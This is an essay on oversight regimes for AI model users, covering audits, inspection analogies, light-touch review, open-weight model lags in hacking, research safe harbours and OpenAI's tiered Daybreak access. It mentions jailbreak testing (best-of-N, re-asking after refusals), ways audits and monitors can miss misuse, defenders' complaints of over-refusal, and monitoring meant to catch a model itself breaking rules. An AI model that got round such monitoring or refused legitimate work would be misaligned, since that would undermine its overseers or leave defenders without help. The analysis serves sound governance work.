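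The check that takes the least effort is self-attestation, in which a firm certifies that it has followed the rules. A provider can ask thousands of customers to do this, and a false statement gives it clear grounds to end a contract. But anyone willing to misuse the model will also lie on the form. Self-attestation works better when the firm must inspect itself before signing and knows that someone else may repeat the inspection. For example, every laboratory registered for select agents has a Responsible Official, who must ensure that each registered space is inspected yearly and document any faults and repairs, and government inspectors also visit.

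If the provider doesn't inspect the firm itself, it has to decide who will. The firm's own auditors know its systems and can see sensitive material without sending it anywhere, but outsiders may doubt that they are impartial. An outside company looks more independent, though it may also sell consulting services to the firm it audits. It will also see some of the clients' unrepaired weaknesses, and protecting these was one reason to prefer audits. For developers, Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists and controls what they can see. The security firm could do something similar, provided the auditor chooses the sample and reports directly to the provider.

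### Inspections of laboratories and data centres

At the end of 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program covered 230 registered organisations and 8,902 people with approved access. It carried out 196 inspections that year. Before anyone gets access, the FBI searches electronic records for legal bars, such as a serious criminal conviction. In 2024 it found 18 people whom the law barred, and the programme granted 4,210 approvals. Seven of the 18 were in the country unlawfully, six had serious convictions, and three were unlawful drug users. A records search can find facts like these, but it is little help in judging what a person with a clean record intends to do.

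How often inspectors return depends on how complicated and dangerous the work is. The Federal Select Agent Program gives laboratories under the CDC's lead a complexity score based on factors including size, the pathogens they hold, work with animals and past compliance. A score of 100 or more usually means a yearly visit. The Department of Agriculture inspects all of its laboratories yearly, and laboratories at the highest containment level also get yearly inspections. Between renewals, the CDC will probably do only a remote inspection of a site that just stores pathogens or currently holds none.

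The United States has designed something similar for computer chips. The Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created the Data Center Validated End User programme, which lets companies send advanced chips to pre-approved data centres in many countries for which they would otherwise need a licence. Applicants must describe their security, how they log and monitor activity, and how much computing power each intended use requires. They must also list their current and potential customers unless something such as a legal prohibition prevents this. The host country's government must also give assurances. Officials from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State evaluate the application. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, says the regulations will name each approved data centre and its location.

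The main intervals in the two programmes are as follows:

| Check | Who does it | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Full inspection to renew a laboratory's registration | Government inspectors | At least every three years |
| Further inspection of a CDC-led laboratory scoring 100 or more | Government inspectors | Yearly |
| Further inspection of a CDC-led laboratory scoring below 100 | Government inspectors | Once between renewals |
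| Records check on each person with access to pathogens | FBI | At least every three years |
| Inspection of each registered laboratory space | The laboratory | Yearly |
| Drill to test the laboratory's security plan | The laboratory | At least yearly |
| Report on chips received, their use and current customers | The data centre | Every six months |
| On-site review of a data centre | US officials | As necessary |

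Both sets of rules were still in place in 2026. The three-year limits and yearly duties for laboratories remained in the eCFR in August. In June the Federal Select Agent Program (2026) published figures on the inspection reports it issued in 2025. A copy of the export regulations that CustomsMobile checked the same month still required data centres to accept on-site reviews, though this is weaker evidence than a record of inspections would be. Trusted status can also end for reasons of general policy. Digital Policy Alert's *Bureau of Industry and Security closure of validated end user programme* records that a related scheme for foreign-owned chip factories in China closed on 31 December 2025.

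Under the chip programme, a data centre declares how much computing power its work needs and later reports how it used that power, so an inspector can compare the two without reading anything confidential. An AI provider could compare the security firm's expected and actual number of requests in the same way. A duty to report on customers would also give the provider some information about end users, such as those of the bank's chatbot.

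The laboratory programme carried out nearly one inspection for every registered organisation in 2024, which shows that regular inspection is practical for a few hundred organisations. It reports no deaths among laboratory workers, and no illnesses among the public, from work with select agents in regulated laboratories since it began in 2003. Inspections may have contributed to this record, but so may training, sealed rooms and protective equipment, and serious accidents might have been rare anyway. A provider could not audit millions of users at that rate, so it would have to reserve audits for the few with the most dangerous access.

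### What an audit can miss

An auditor can examine only what somebody recorded. In 2024 the Select Agent Program notified the FBI of 14 security-related matters, nine of which concerned missing pathogens or toxins. In one of those nine cases, the laboratory later found the missing material. The other eight involved poor record-keeping, such as staff using or destroying material without updating the inventory. These findings are reassuring about theft, but they show that even laboratories that expect frequent inspections make mistakes in their records. When a vial listed in the inventory is missing from the freezer, an inspector cannot tell at first whether someone stole it or a scientist forgot to update the inventory.

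The inspector can count the vials and compare them with the log, but copying an AI model's answer doesn't reduce any physical stock that an auditor could count. The provider's count of requests can reveal missing entries, but not a false purpose. Suppose a tester at the security firm attacks a company that never hired the firm, and records the requests under the name of a real client. The number of requests will match the bill, and each one will look like ordinary penetration testing. To catch this, the auditor would have to notice that the technical details did not fit the client's network.

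An audit also comes after the event, usually too late to stop attacks as fast as those Anthropic described. Even when an inspector finds a problem, someone has to be available to respond. During a lapse in federal funding in autumn 2025, the Federal Select Agent Program worked with limited staff for 43 days. It sent 19 of that year's 164 inspection reports late, 38 to 57 business days after the inspections. Every report in the previous three years had been on time.

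The American government requires laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens to have security monitoring as well as inspections. Whenever a registered area is empty, it must have intruder alarms and people monitoring them. Guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes, unless the barriers can delay an intruder until they do. Stored smallpox virus must also be under monitored video surveillance. The laboratories run these systems themselves, and government inspectors check that they comply. An AI provider could similarly ask the security firm to run classifiers on its own requests, and the auditor would check that the classifiers worked and that somebody had acted on their warnings.

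## The case for light-touch review

Very few uses of AI are as dangerous as storing smallpox. A student's request to summarise an essay doesn't need inspection, and supporters of light-touch review think that most business customers don't need it either. They would have software refuse plainly dangerous requests and would review other uses only after a complaint or an incident.

Supporters of light-touch review give four reasons. First, most uses carry little risk. Second, a determined attacker can download a model and run it unmonitored, so monitoring hosted models adds little. Third, checks burden small organisations defending themselves more than they burden attackers. Fourth, independent research suffers when the company under study can watch the researchers or shut them out. These reasons are separate, so someone who thinks monitoring stops many attackers can still worry about its effect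 on researchers.

### Zero data retention as an example

Suppose an accounting firm uses one of a provider's ordinary models under zero data retention. It agrees to terms that forbid uses such as fraud and hacking. When its software sends a request, the provider checks the API key and the firm's rate limit, which is the number of requests it can send in a given time. A classifier may then score the request, and the model answers or declines. The provider deletes the text of the request and the response once the firm has received the response.

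Until then, the provider has done much the same as it would under continuous monitoring, but it will have nothing to compare the firm's next request with.

The provider can still count requests and record when they arrive. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on AI and cybersecurity by Shaun Ee, Jam Kraprayoon and colleagues for the research institute IAPS, recommends monitoring the volume and timing of requests, failed logins and the use of access keys. Requests at unusual times might reveal a stolen key, unless the thief used it only during normal working hours.

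Suppose a stranger complains that someone used the firm's account to write fraudulent invoices. The provider can see that the account was busy that week, but not what anyone wrote. It has to ask the firm for records, and if the firm kept none, the provider must decide on the complaint alone, with no evidence that could clear an honest firm.

A provider that doesn't keep old requests can still restrict users. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (April 2026), a plan for getting AI tools to people who defend computer systems, lists measures such as stricter blocking, smaller quotas, a fresh login check and removal of access. None of these requires stored requests, although a provider without them will less often know when to act.

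OpenAI is more cautious about zero data retention for models that refuse less. That same month it released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version with fewer restrictions on security work. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warns that access to such models may come with limits on zero data retention, particularly for customers who reach them through another company's platform, where OpenAI may know less about the user and the purpose.

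### When most uses are harmless

OpenAI says that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week and that they send it over 15 million messages a month asking whether something is a scam. OpenAI's plan does not estimate how common misuse is, but very likely only a tiny share of these users are planning an attack.

If misuse is rare, even a good classifier will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose 1 conversation in 100,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 90% of the dangerous ones but also flags 1 harmless conversation in 1,000. Out of a million conversations, it would flag about 1,009, and only 9 of those would be dangerous. Reviewers would read about 111 harmless conversations for each dangerous one they found.

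That is a good reason not to have people read whatever a classifier flags on an ordinary chatbot, but it doesn't show that the total harm is small, because one user can do a great deal of harm. The attackers who copied login tokens from more than 40 companies in 34 hours would barely affect an average over millions of users.

The argument for light-touch review is stronger when it rests on what the model can do. If a model can't give an attacker much help, a provider loses little by failing to notice attackers, however many there are. But OpenAI concedes in its plan that criminals do not need the most advanced models to cause real harm, and the French agency that filled 70 invented news sites needed only a system that could rewrite articles. A provider that watches its weaker models lightly is therefore accepting some fraud and propaganda in order to leave everyone else alone. Many people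 would accept that tradeoff when the risk is spam, though hardly anyone would when it is help with a pathogen.

### Differential access

*Asymmetry by Design* applies the point about models to cybersecurity policy. It proposes "differential access", which means shaping who can use powerful AI tools so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. Ee and his colleagues complain that developers usually ask how criminals might misuse a capability, but not whether important defenders could use it safely. They describe three approaches, which a developer can combine.

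Under "promote access", the developer spreads the tool as widely as it can, perhaps by publishing the weights or offering early access and financial help. "Manage access" means choosing users more carefully. A large software supplier might get the model with few safeguards, while a smaller security firm could use it to show that a weakness is real but not to plan a whole attack. "Deny by default" restricts the tool to a few vetted users under continuous monitoring. Ee and colleagues reserve this for extreme cases, such as a system that would give poorly funded hackers the abilities of a state.

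The choice of oversight depends first on how capable the model is. One proposal rates hacking skill from 0 (none) to 6 (equal to a well-resourced state), on a scale based on one that Britain's AI Security Institute uses. Under this proposal, the developer should go by the model's highest score, so a model that scores 2 in one area of hacking and 5 in another counts as a 5. The proposal uses capability as a stand-in for risk because real-world risk is difficult to estimate.

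In their view, promoting access is appropriate when the model's abilities are modest, like those of widely available open models. It may also make sense for a stronger model if open models already match it, or if the tool would help a particular group of defenders close a gap. As abilities grow, the developer should promote the tool only to defenders who can keep it secure and whose work protects many others.

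Even for weaker models, the proposal calls for misuse monitoring and rules for governing the tool "whenever possible", and it lists a lack of oversight among the drawbacks of promoting access. It therefore supports light-touch review only for these models, and with reservations. It also notes that competing developers have a commercial reason to offer less monitoring or shorter data retention, since customers like privacy. This could spread light oversight to models that are too capable for it.

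### Attackers who can download a model

A provider can monitor only the use of models on its own servers. If an attacker can download a model that is nearly as good, monitoring may inconvenience honest customers and only cause the attacker to switch models. The strength of this argument depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones.

The research organisation Epoch AI compares AI models on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It had put the gap at three months in October 2025.

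The gap in hacking looks somewhat longer. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported tests of two Chinese open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also ran simulated attacks on whole networks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months before it. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

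Lyptus Research arrived at about 5.7 months from its own set of 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which collects the organisation's work on the subject, has the newest figure.

| Who measured | When | What they measured | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
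| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Lyptus Research | 2026 | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

If these lags continue, a provider that monitors a new model closely can expect the main benefit to last about half a year. After that, an attacker can get similar help from a model that no one monitors. The open models' built-in safeguards hardly slowed AISI's testers. When V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, they asked again.

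Price does not protect anyone either. At the developers' advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus, against an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Later in 2026, researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes in six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. Real attackers are also trying open models. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

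A lag in months can still mislead, because it shows how long ago a closed model reached the open model's present level, not how much better the newest closed model is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model already scored 60. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but it also found the model significantly weaker than the strongest closed American ones.

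Some months of lag also matter more than others. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. If open models take a year to do so, monitoring those two models will have been more useful than the average lag suggests.

Results also vary from test to test. Z.ai reports that its GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known weaknesses but trailed both at developing ways to exploit them. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private tests and concludes that public ones may understate the gap by almost a factor of two. However, private testers often run open models through outside hosts, and a host that runs a model badly would make the gap look larger than it is.

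Attackers' behavior is better evidence than any of these scores. The attackers in Anthropic's published cases used Claude, although they could have downloaded a free model. Perhaps Claude was better at the job or easier to use, and an attacker with a stolen key pays nothing for it anyway. Anthropic can't see the attackers who chose an open model, so its cases don't show how many have switched, but they do show that enough remain on a hosted service to make watching it worthwhile.

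An attacker who switches to an open model may still face some supervision. The largest open models need expensive hardware, and anyone who rents it becomes another company's customer. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card took up to a year to match the frontier. If monitoring drives a criminal to a model that is six months older, the victims at least have six more months to repair their systems.

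The argument therefore helps a provider decide when to relax its monitoring more than it justifies never monitoring. The provider could watch a new model closely and then loosen its checks as open models catch up, which is close to what *Asymmetry by Design* recommends. Open developers may also hesitate to release a model widely. In August 2026 Z.ai gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, in controlled environments. The restriction may have been meant to keep the model from attackers, but it didn't last long, and by October Epoch AI was listing GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model in cybersecurity.

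### The burden on small defenders

Jaya Baloo, who runs operations and security at the security company Aisle, argues that restricting AI models hurts defenders more than attackers. In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, she points out that defenders need to be able to find a weakness to fix it, and that security teams are always short of time, people and tools. They also have to wait for purchasing approval, while criminals don't. Large companies can hire more staff to make up for a missing tool, but small public bodies can't. She compares the restrictions with American export controls on encryption in the 1990s, which she thinks mainly delayed defenders.

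Baloo's company stands to gain from wide access, and she offers a historical comparison where a measurement would be more convincing. She concedes that restrictions buy time and can reduce the number of people able to carry out a sophisticated attack, though she says they don't stop a capable state.

Her complaint is mostly about withholding a model, not about monitoring its users. If a provider stores a small water company's requests for 30 days, the company has no forms to fill in. An audit would take much more of its staff's time, and vetting falls somewhere between. WWT's *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, a post from a technology supplier, says that some applicants for verified access report approval within a business day. One day is a small burden, though applicants who waited a month may not have reported it. On the whole, concern for small defenders is a better argument against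 audits than against automated monitoring.

OpenAI makes a related case for wide access. In April 2026 Anthropic was giving Mythos to a small group of organisations through its Project Glasswing partnership. IAPS's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* counts 12 major technology firms among the partnership's launch partners and finds that federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure were less involved. OpenAI was meanwhile expanding its own programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and then to vetted government offices at every level. Gold reports in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* that Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, told CNN that defensive tools should not be only for "the Fortune 50".

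OpenAI argues that attackers will use whatever they can get and that these abilities will spread regardless, so society gains most by equipping defenders first. It also thinks no company should decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. This is an argument for broad access, and OpenAI does not propose dropping the checks. In its April plan, it rejects "unrestricted release", says that more powerful or permissive models call for stronger vetting and monitoring, and describes offline monitoring. Only ordinary users of ordinary models might get light-touch review, and they would still be subject to classifiers.

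Small organisations may need help getting access rather than fewer checks. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) revisit their earlier proposal and argue that developers and governments should move from managing access to promoting it. They compare restricted access to a pandemic lockdown, which gives people time to prepare but doesn't cure anyone. They expect that time to be short because they estimate that open models lag by about eight months, slightly longer than the later measurements.

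Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to use the time to decide which defenders most need help, pay for tools that work in a hospital or a water company, and send engineers to install them. Many hospitals and water companies have old equipment and hardly any security staff. If Ee and Kraprayoon are right, a hospital with unlimited, unmonitored access to a powerful model might still get little use from it. They regard managed access as a useful complement to this help, so promoting access, as they mean it, takes more work than light-touch review and is not a form of it.

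It is also uncertain whether attackers or defenders benefit first when everyone has the same tool. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks such defences can protect many others. But The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who answers that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

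### Researchers who study the provider

Suppose a university researcher wants to know how easily people can talk a chatbot into explaining how to make a bomb. She sends it hundreds of versions of the question. A classifier can't distinguish this from best-of-N jailbreaking, so the provider may close her account. The provider also has a reason to want it closed, because her results could embarrass the company.

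In July 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Almost a year later, according to the Federation of American Scientists, few had kept the promise, and leading companies' terms of service prohibited research into safety and trustworthiness. More than 350 researchers and advocates had already signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for a "safe harbour", a promise to protect people who test AI systems in good faith.

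The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* summarises the proposal, which asks developers for two voluntary commitments. Under the legal commitment, a company would not sue researchers who work in the public interest and follow agreed rules, such as disclosing weaknesses responsibly. Under the technical commitment, it would not suspend their accounts for such work. Developers' own research programmes don't solve the problem, because the company still chooses who may study it.

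Progress has been slow. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection. The US Copyright Office gave researchers some help when it considered section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids breaking digital locks. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that some common ways of testing AI probably don't violate the section. But the Office did not create an exemption, and other techniques could still violate section 1201 or the main American law against hacking.

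SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) reports that in January 2026 HackerOne, a company that helps organisations find flaws in their systems, launched a standard promise of protection for AI researchers. An organisation that adopts it authorises good-faith testing of its AI systems. This helps researchers who study those organisations, but presumably not those who study developers that have not adopted it.

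A safe harbour solves a different problem from light-touch review. It stops a company from punishing the researcher, but the company can still read her requests and correct the faults she is measuring before she publishes. Zero data retention stops the company from keeping those requests, but an automatic check can still lock her out. Researchers care about confidentiality. *How far behind are open models?* reports that Epoch AI and the testing organisation METR choose carefully which hosts run open models on their private tests, because a developer that obtained the questions could train its next model on them.

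An attacker could claim to be a researcher. The disclosure rules help, because someone who has used a weakness against a real victim can't say that he was only reporting it. They help less before any attack, when the researcher and the attacker may have sent the same requests. If the provider has kept no record, it will have to rely on what each of them tells it.

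## The case for scaling oversight with trust and risk

A provider can oversee some users more closely than others. It could leave a student's essays unreviewed, audit an ordinary business customer once a year, and closely watch anyone who can switch off a model's refusals. The principle is that oversight should rise with the harm a user's access makes possible and fall with evidence that the user is trustworthy.

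If a provider trusts two users equally, it should watch more closely the one whose access could do more harm, and if their access is equally dangerous, the one it has less reason to trust. Few people would dispute either claim, but the provider can't use them to compare an anonymous student with a government institute, which deserves more trust and could also do far more damage.

### When trust and risk are both high

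A provider can compare the two users by multiplying the chance that each will misuse the access or lose control of it by the harm that would follow. If the chance is 5% for the student and the harm would average $100, the expected harm is $5. If the chance is only 0.1% for the institute but the harm would average $1 billion, the expected harm is $1 million. The provider then has much more reason to watch the institute, even though it is 50 times less likely to fail. Nobody can measure such figures accurately, but the ratio between the two expected harms would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 200,000 to reverse the order.

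Vetting also lowers some risks more than others. Suppose it cuts the chance that a security firm's staff will misuse a model from 5% to 0.1%, but leaves a 1% chance that somebody will steal the firm's access key. The total risk falls from about 6% to 1.1%. Further vetting of the staff can't bring it below 1%, but better account security could, so it makes sense to require stronger security from users with more dangerous access.

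Even strong evidence that a user is trustworthy is therefore a weak reason to stop monitoring them, though it is a good reason to let them do more. The provider can answer requests from the institute that it would refuse from a stranger, and when a classifier flags something, a reviewer can call the institute before suspending anyone.

The main argument for watching such users less is that thieves may want the stored requests. The institute's requests, for example, may describe how to get round an unreleased model's safeguards. The institute could reduce this danger by holding the records and running the checks itself, while an outsider confirms that it does. If nobody ran checks, a thief with the institute's login might go unnoticed for weeks.

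### How OpenAI's Daybreak works

OpenAI's programme for security work began as Trusted Access for Cyber. In June 2026 OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, the same model with looser safeguards for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised model for work such as breaking into a client's network with permission. OpenAI thought the second option could handle the vast majority of legitimate defensive work.

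Many defenders still found that leading models refused too often, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for everyday defence, such as analysing malicious software or checking that a repair works. Daybreak Red is for advanced testing and research, such as proving that an attacker could exploit a weakness. Everyone else has standard access. By the end of November 2026, the tiers worked as follows:

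| Models | Standard | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with an exception | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, for existing users only |
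| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after separate approval |

As an exception, Blue users whose organisation also has Red approval can get reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra and the two GPT-6.1 models.

A Blue user who can get reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol usually can't get them on Astra, although OpenAI knows just as much about the user. The likely reason is that Astra is better at hacking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level of hacking ability. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

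Individual adults, businesses and governments can apply for Blue. Individuals need a paid plan, stricter login settings and a hardware security key. A business has to pass an identity check run by the company Persona, and then OpenAI makes its own checks. Only organisations can apply for Red, though OpenAI says a few individuals may have it as an exception.

Even after approval, an administrator has to enable Daybreak for particular staff or a particular project, and in most cases the user must then turn it on for each request. This keeps the looser setting out of ordinary work. It offers less protection against theft, because someone who steals a key from an enabled project can also turn the setting on.

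OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* lists further conditions for GPT-6 Cyber. An organisation with Red must make its staff log in through a single company-controlled system. By default, GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from network addresses the customer has registered, so a stolen key would be useless from anywhere else. Projects with zero data retention generally also need Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's system for running safety checks on such customers.

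OpenAI's ban on passing access to others covers "externally offered security services" as well as resale. This exclusion is probably aimed at services that let clients' own requests reach the model. It probably doesn't cover the firm in the earlier example, which clients hire to test their networks, because OpenAI lets approved users test other people's systems with explicit permission. OpenAI directs customers with outward-facing products to a separate partner programme.

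### What approval changes

For GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue removed the filters that screen hacking requests but left in place the refusals that the model had learned in training.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows how much the level of access changes what a user can do. The company wrote a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several weaknesses into one attack, and counted how many each model completed. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with standard access and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. These requests resemble the work that Red is for, so the test is a poor measure of how useful Blue is for ordinary defence, but it does show that the big increase in what a user can do comes between Blue and Red. In one of OpenAI's examples, only GPT-5.6-Cyber supplied a program that decrypts a browser's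 stored cookies without triggering the Mac's password prompts.

A model that completes 95% of such requests provides little protection through refusals, so the protection has to come from knowing who the users are and monitoring what they do. When OpenAI introduced the tiers, it said it controlled access through identity checks, account security, monitoring, limits on approved use and legal declarations. Approved users remained subject to monitoring, and approval alone does not stop OpenAI from storing their requests.

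OpenAI tightened oversight further with GPT-6 Cyber, which it introduced on 5 November 2026 in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. The model had found at least 81 previously unknown weaknesses in the Firefox browser. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), relaying CyberScoop's reporting, says the model checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour. OpenAI also added identity requirements and monitoring, partly to catch the model itself breaking rules. The customers that OpenAI has vetted most thoroughly therefore face some of its closest oversight.

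### Three wider schemes

Three proposals from 2026 apply similar reasoning beyond security work. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, covers programs that learn from biological data and make predictions or designs. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) ranks the data that someone could use to train such programs. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* covers AI systems in general.

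| Scheme | What it ranks | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carter and Butchello | Biological AI tools, in four levels | Anyone may download the whole model | To download: an identified user with a specific project. To use a hosted version: an identified user with a reason, under monitoring |
| Bloomfield and colleagues | New pathogen data, in five levels | No restrictions; monitoring is optional | Screening in advance, then work in a secure environment with logs and facial recognition |
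| *MAIAM* | AI systems, in three tiers | Anonymous use and open weights | Vetted organisations only, with identity checks, full logging and revocable access |

Carter and Butchello drew on interviews with tool developers, funders and biosecurity experts. Their lowest level includes a model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules. Their highest level includes a model trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and checked against new laboratory results for different variants.

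The proposal's most useful idea is that the checks should depend on how the user gets the tool. At level 2, anyone may use a hosted tool, but people who want to download it must show who they are and that they belong to a relevant institution or group. At level 4, someone downloading the model needs a specific project, and the developer might check grant documents and contact a colleague who knows the plans. A user of the hosted version needs only to pass identity checks and have a good reason for access. The provider can ask less about hosted users because it can watch how they use the tool.

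Providers of hosted tools could start monitoring by counting each user's queries and asking heavy users for more information. They could also flag requests for designs that involve a high-risk pathogen. Carter and Butchello admit that many of these methods need more development before they can catch real dangers without obstructing legitimate work.

Under Bloomfield and colleagues' Biosecurity Data Levels, monitoring and vetting both increase with the risk of the data. The levels run from BDL-0, which covers the vast majority of biological data, to BDL-4, which covers data that could teach a model how to make pandemic viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease. Each level keeps the requirements of the one below and adds more. BDL-1 requires records of who used the data, limits on downloads and software that looks for unusual behaviour. BDL-2 adds identity checks, hardware keys and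 hidden marks that help trace leaked data.

At BDL-3, someone must approve the planned use, and the data stays in a "trusted research environment". Researchers send their programs to the data, and only results that pass a check can leave. The environment may also contain decoy data that no honest project would need, and may track each researcher's typing patterns to detect impostors. BDL-4 adds screening before access, so a virologist who has passed the strictest vetting is also monitored the most closely.

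Some of these measures aren't practical yet. Software needs months of observation to learn how a person types, and marks in genetic data may not survive editing or laboratory work. Bloomfield and colleagues also warn that keeping sensitive data hidden throughout the research may be impossible.

*MAIAM* assigns each AI system to a tier by its capability, autonomy, the field it works in, and its intended use and demonstrated safety. If these point to different tiers, the system goes in the highest. This guards against treating a moderately capable system as harmless when it can acquire money or start copies of itself. But the rule can be too strict. Any system intended for operational use in aviation or finance belongs in Tier 3, so a modest program for planning aircraft repairs could face the same controls as the most powerful models.

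The proposal also gives a formula for how broad access to a system may be. Permitted access narrows as the system's capability, autonomy and possible consequences grow, and widens as the system proves safer. Every quantity in the formula describes the system rather than the user. *MAIAM* requires organisations in Tier 3 to be vetted, but it has no way to relax oversight for an organisation that has behaved well for years.

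All three schemes allow anonymous use at the lowest level. At the highest level, they monitor even users with good reputations, except where a user downloads a biological model and nobody can monitor it.

### A regime for each kind of user

The table below combines these proposals with the arguments for the three regimes, and no published scheme contains it. An unknown user has given little more than an email address or payment details. A vetted user has passed checks on identity, purpose and accountability. A proven user has also passed audits and followed the rules for some time while holding similar access.

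| | Unknown user | Vetted user | Proven user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Light-touch review | Light-touch review | Light-touch review |
| Medium risk | Continuous monitoring, with stored requests | Periodic audits, with live classifiers | Random or triggered audits, with live classifiers |
| High risk | No access | Continuous monitoring and regular audits | Continuous monitoring, with the user holding the records where possible, and occasional audits |

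Risk is low when an ordinary model gives an attacker little extra help. It is medium when a strong general model has most of its safeguards on, and high when a model could help someone do severe harm and seldom refuses. The risk depends on the settings as well as the model, so the security firm moves from medium to high risk when it switches on GPT-5.6-Cyber.

Light-touch review of unknown, low-risk users will let some spam and fraud through. To catch more of it, the provider would have to store what millions of honest people write, which seems unjustified when the harm is small and victims can often recover from it.

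Refusing high-risk access to unknown users will exclude some honest people, such as an independent researcher with no institution behind her. But if the provider doesn't know who is asking and the model hardly ever refuses, the provider has to rely entirely on noticing misuse in time. The researcher can ask an institution to sponsor her, as Feldman and colleagues propose for biologists, and use a version with ordinary safeguards until one agrees.

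The weakest entry is the one for vetted users at medium risk, because an audit might reveal a stolen key months too late. A provider can reduce this danger by accepting requests only from registered addresses and looking for unusual volumes of requests. If it can't, it should keep storing these users' requests as well.

High-risk access calls for continuous monitoring even when the user has a proven record, because a thief could do just as much damage with that user's login as with a newcomer's. A government institute that has tested models safely for years may find this insulting, and could fairly ask what else it must do to earn trust. Its record can justify fewer audits, control over its own data and quicker answers when something goes wrong.

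### How users gain and lose trust

Behaving well for a while is the simplest way to earn trust, but it does little to rule out patient attackers, who also behave well while they wait for better access. Suppose 1% of approved users are such attackers, and over six months 99% of honest users and 90% of attackers keep a clean record. Attackers then make up about 0.9% of the users with clean records, down only slightly from 1%.

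Evidence counts for more when it is hard to fake, such as an auditor's finding that the security firm's logs match its clients' written permissions, or a client's confirmation that it ordered a particular test. A firm that promptly reports its own lost key also gives the provider a reason to trust it, and punishing it for the report would teach other firms to keep quiet.

Trusting an organisation with one kind of access shouldn't automatically mean trusting it with another. In Daybreak, approval for Blue doesn't include Red, and approval for Red doesn't include GPT-6 Cyber. An organisation that has analysed malicious software responsibly has given some evidence of its honesty, but has not necessarily shown that it can keep a working attack from escaping onto the internet.

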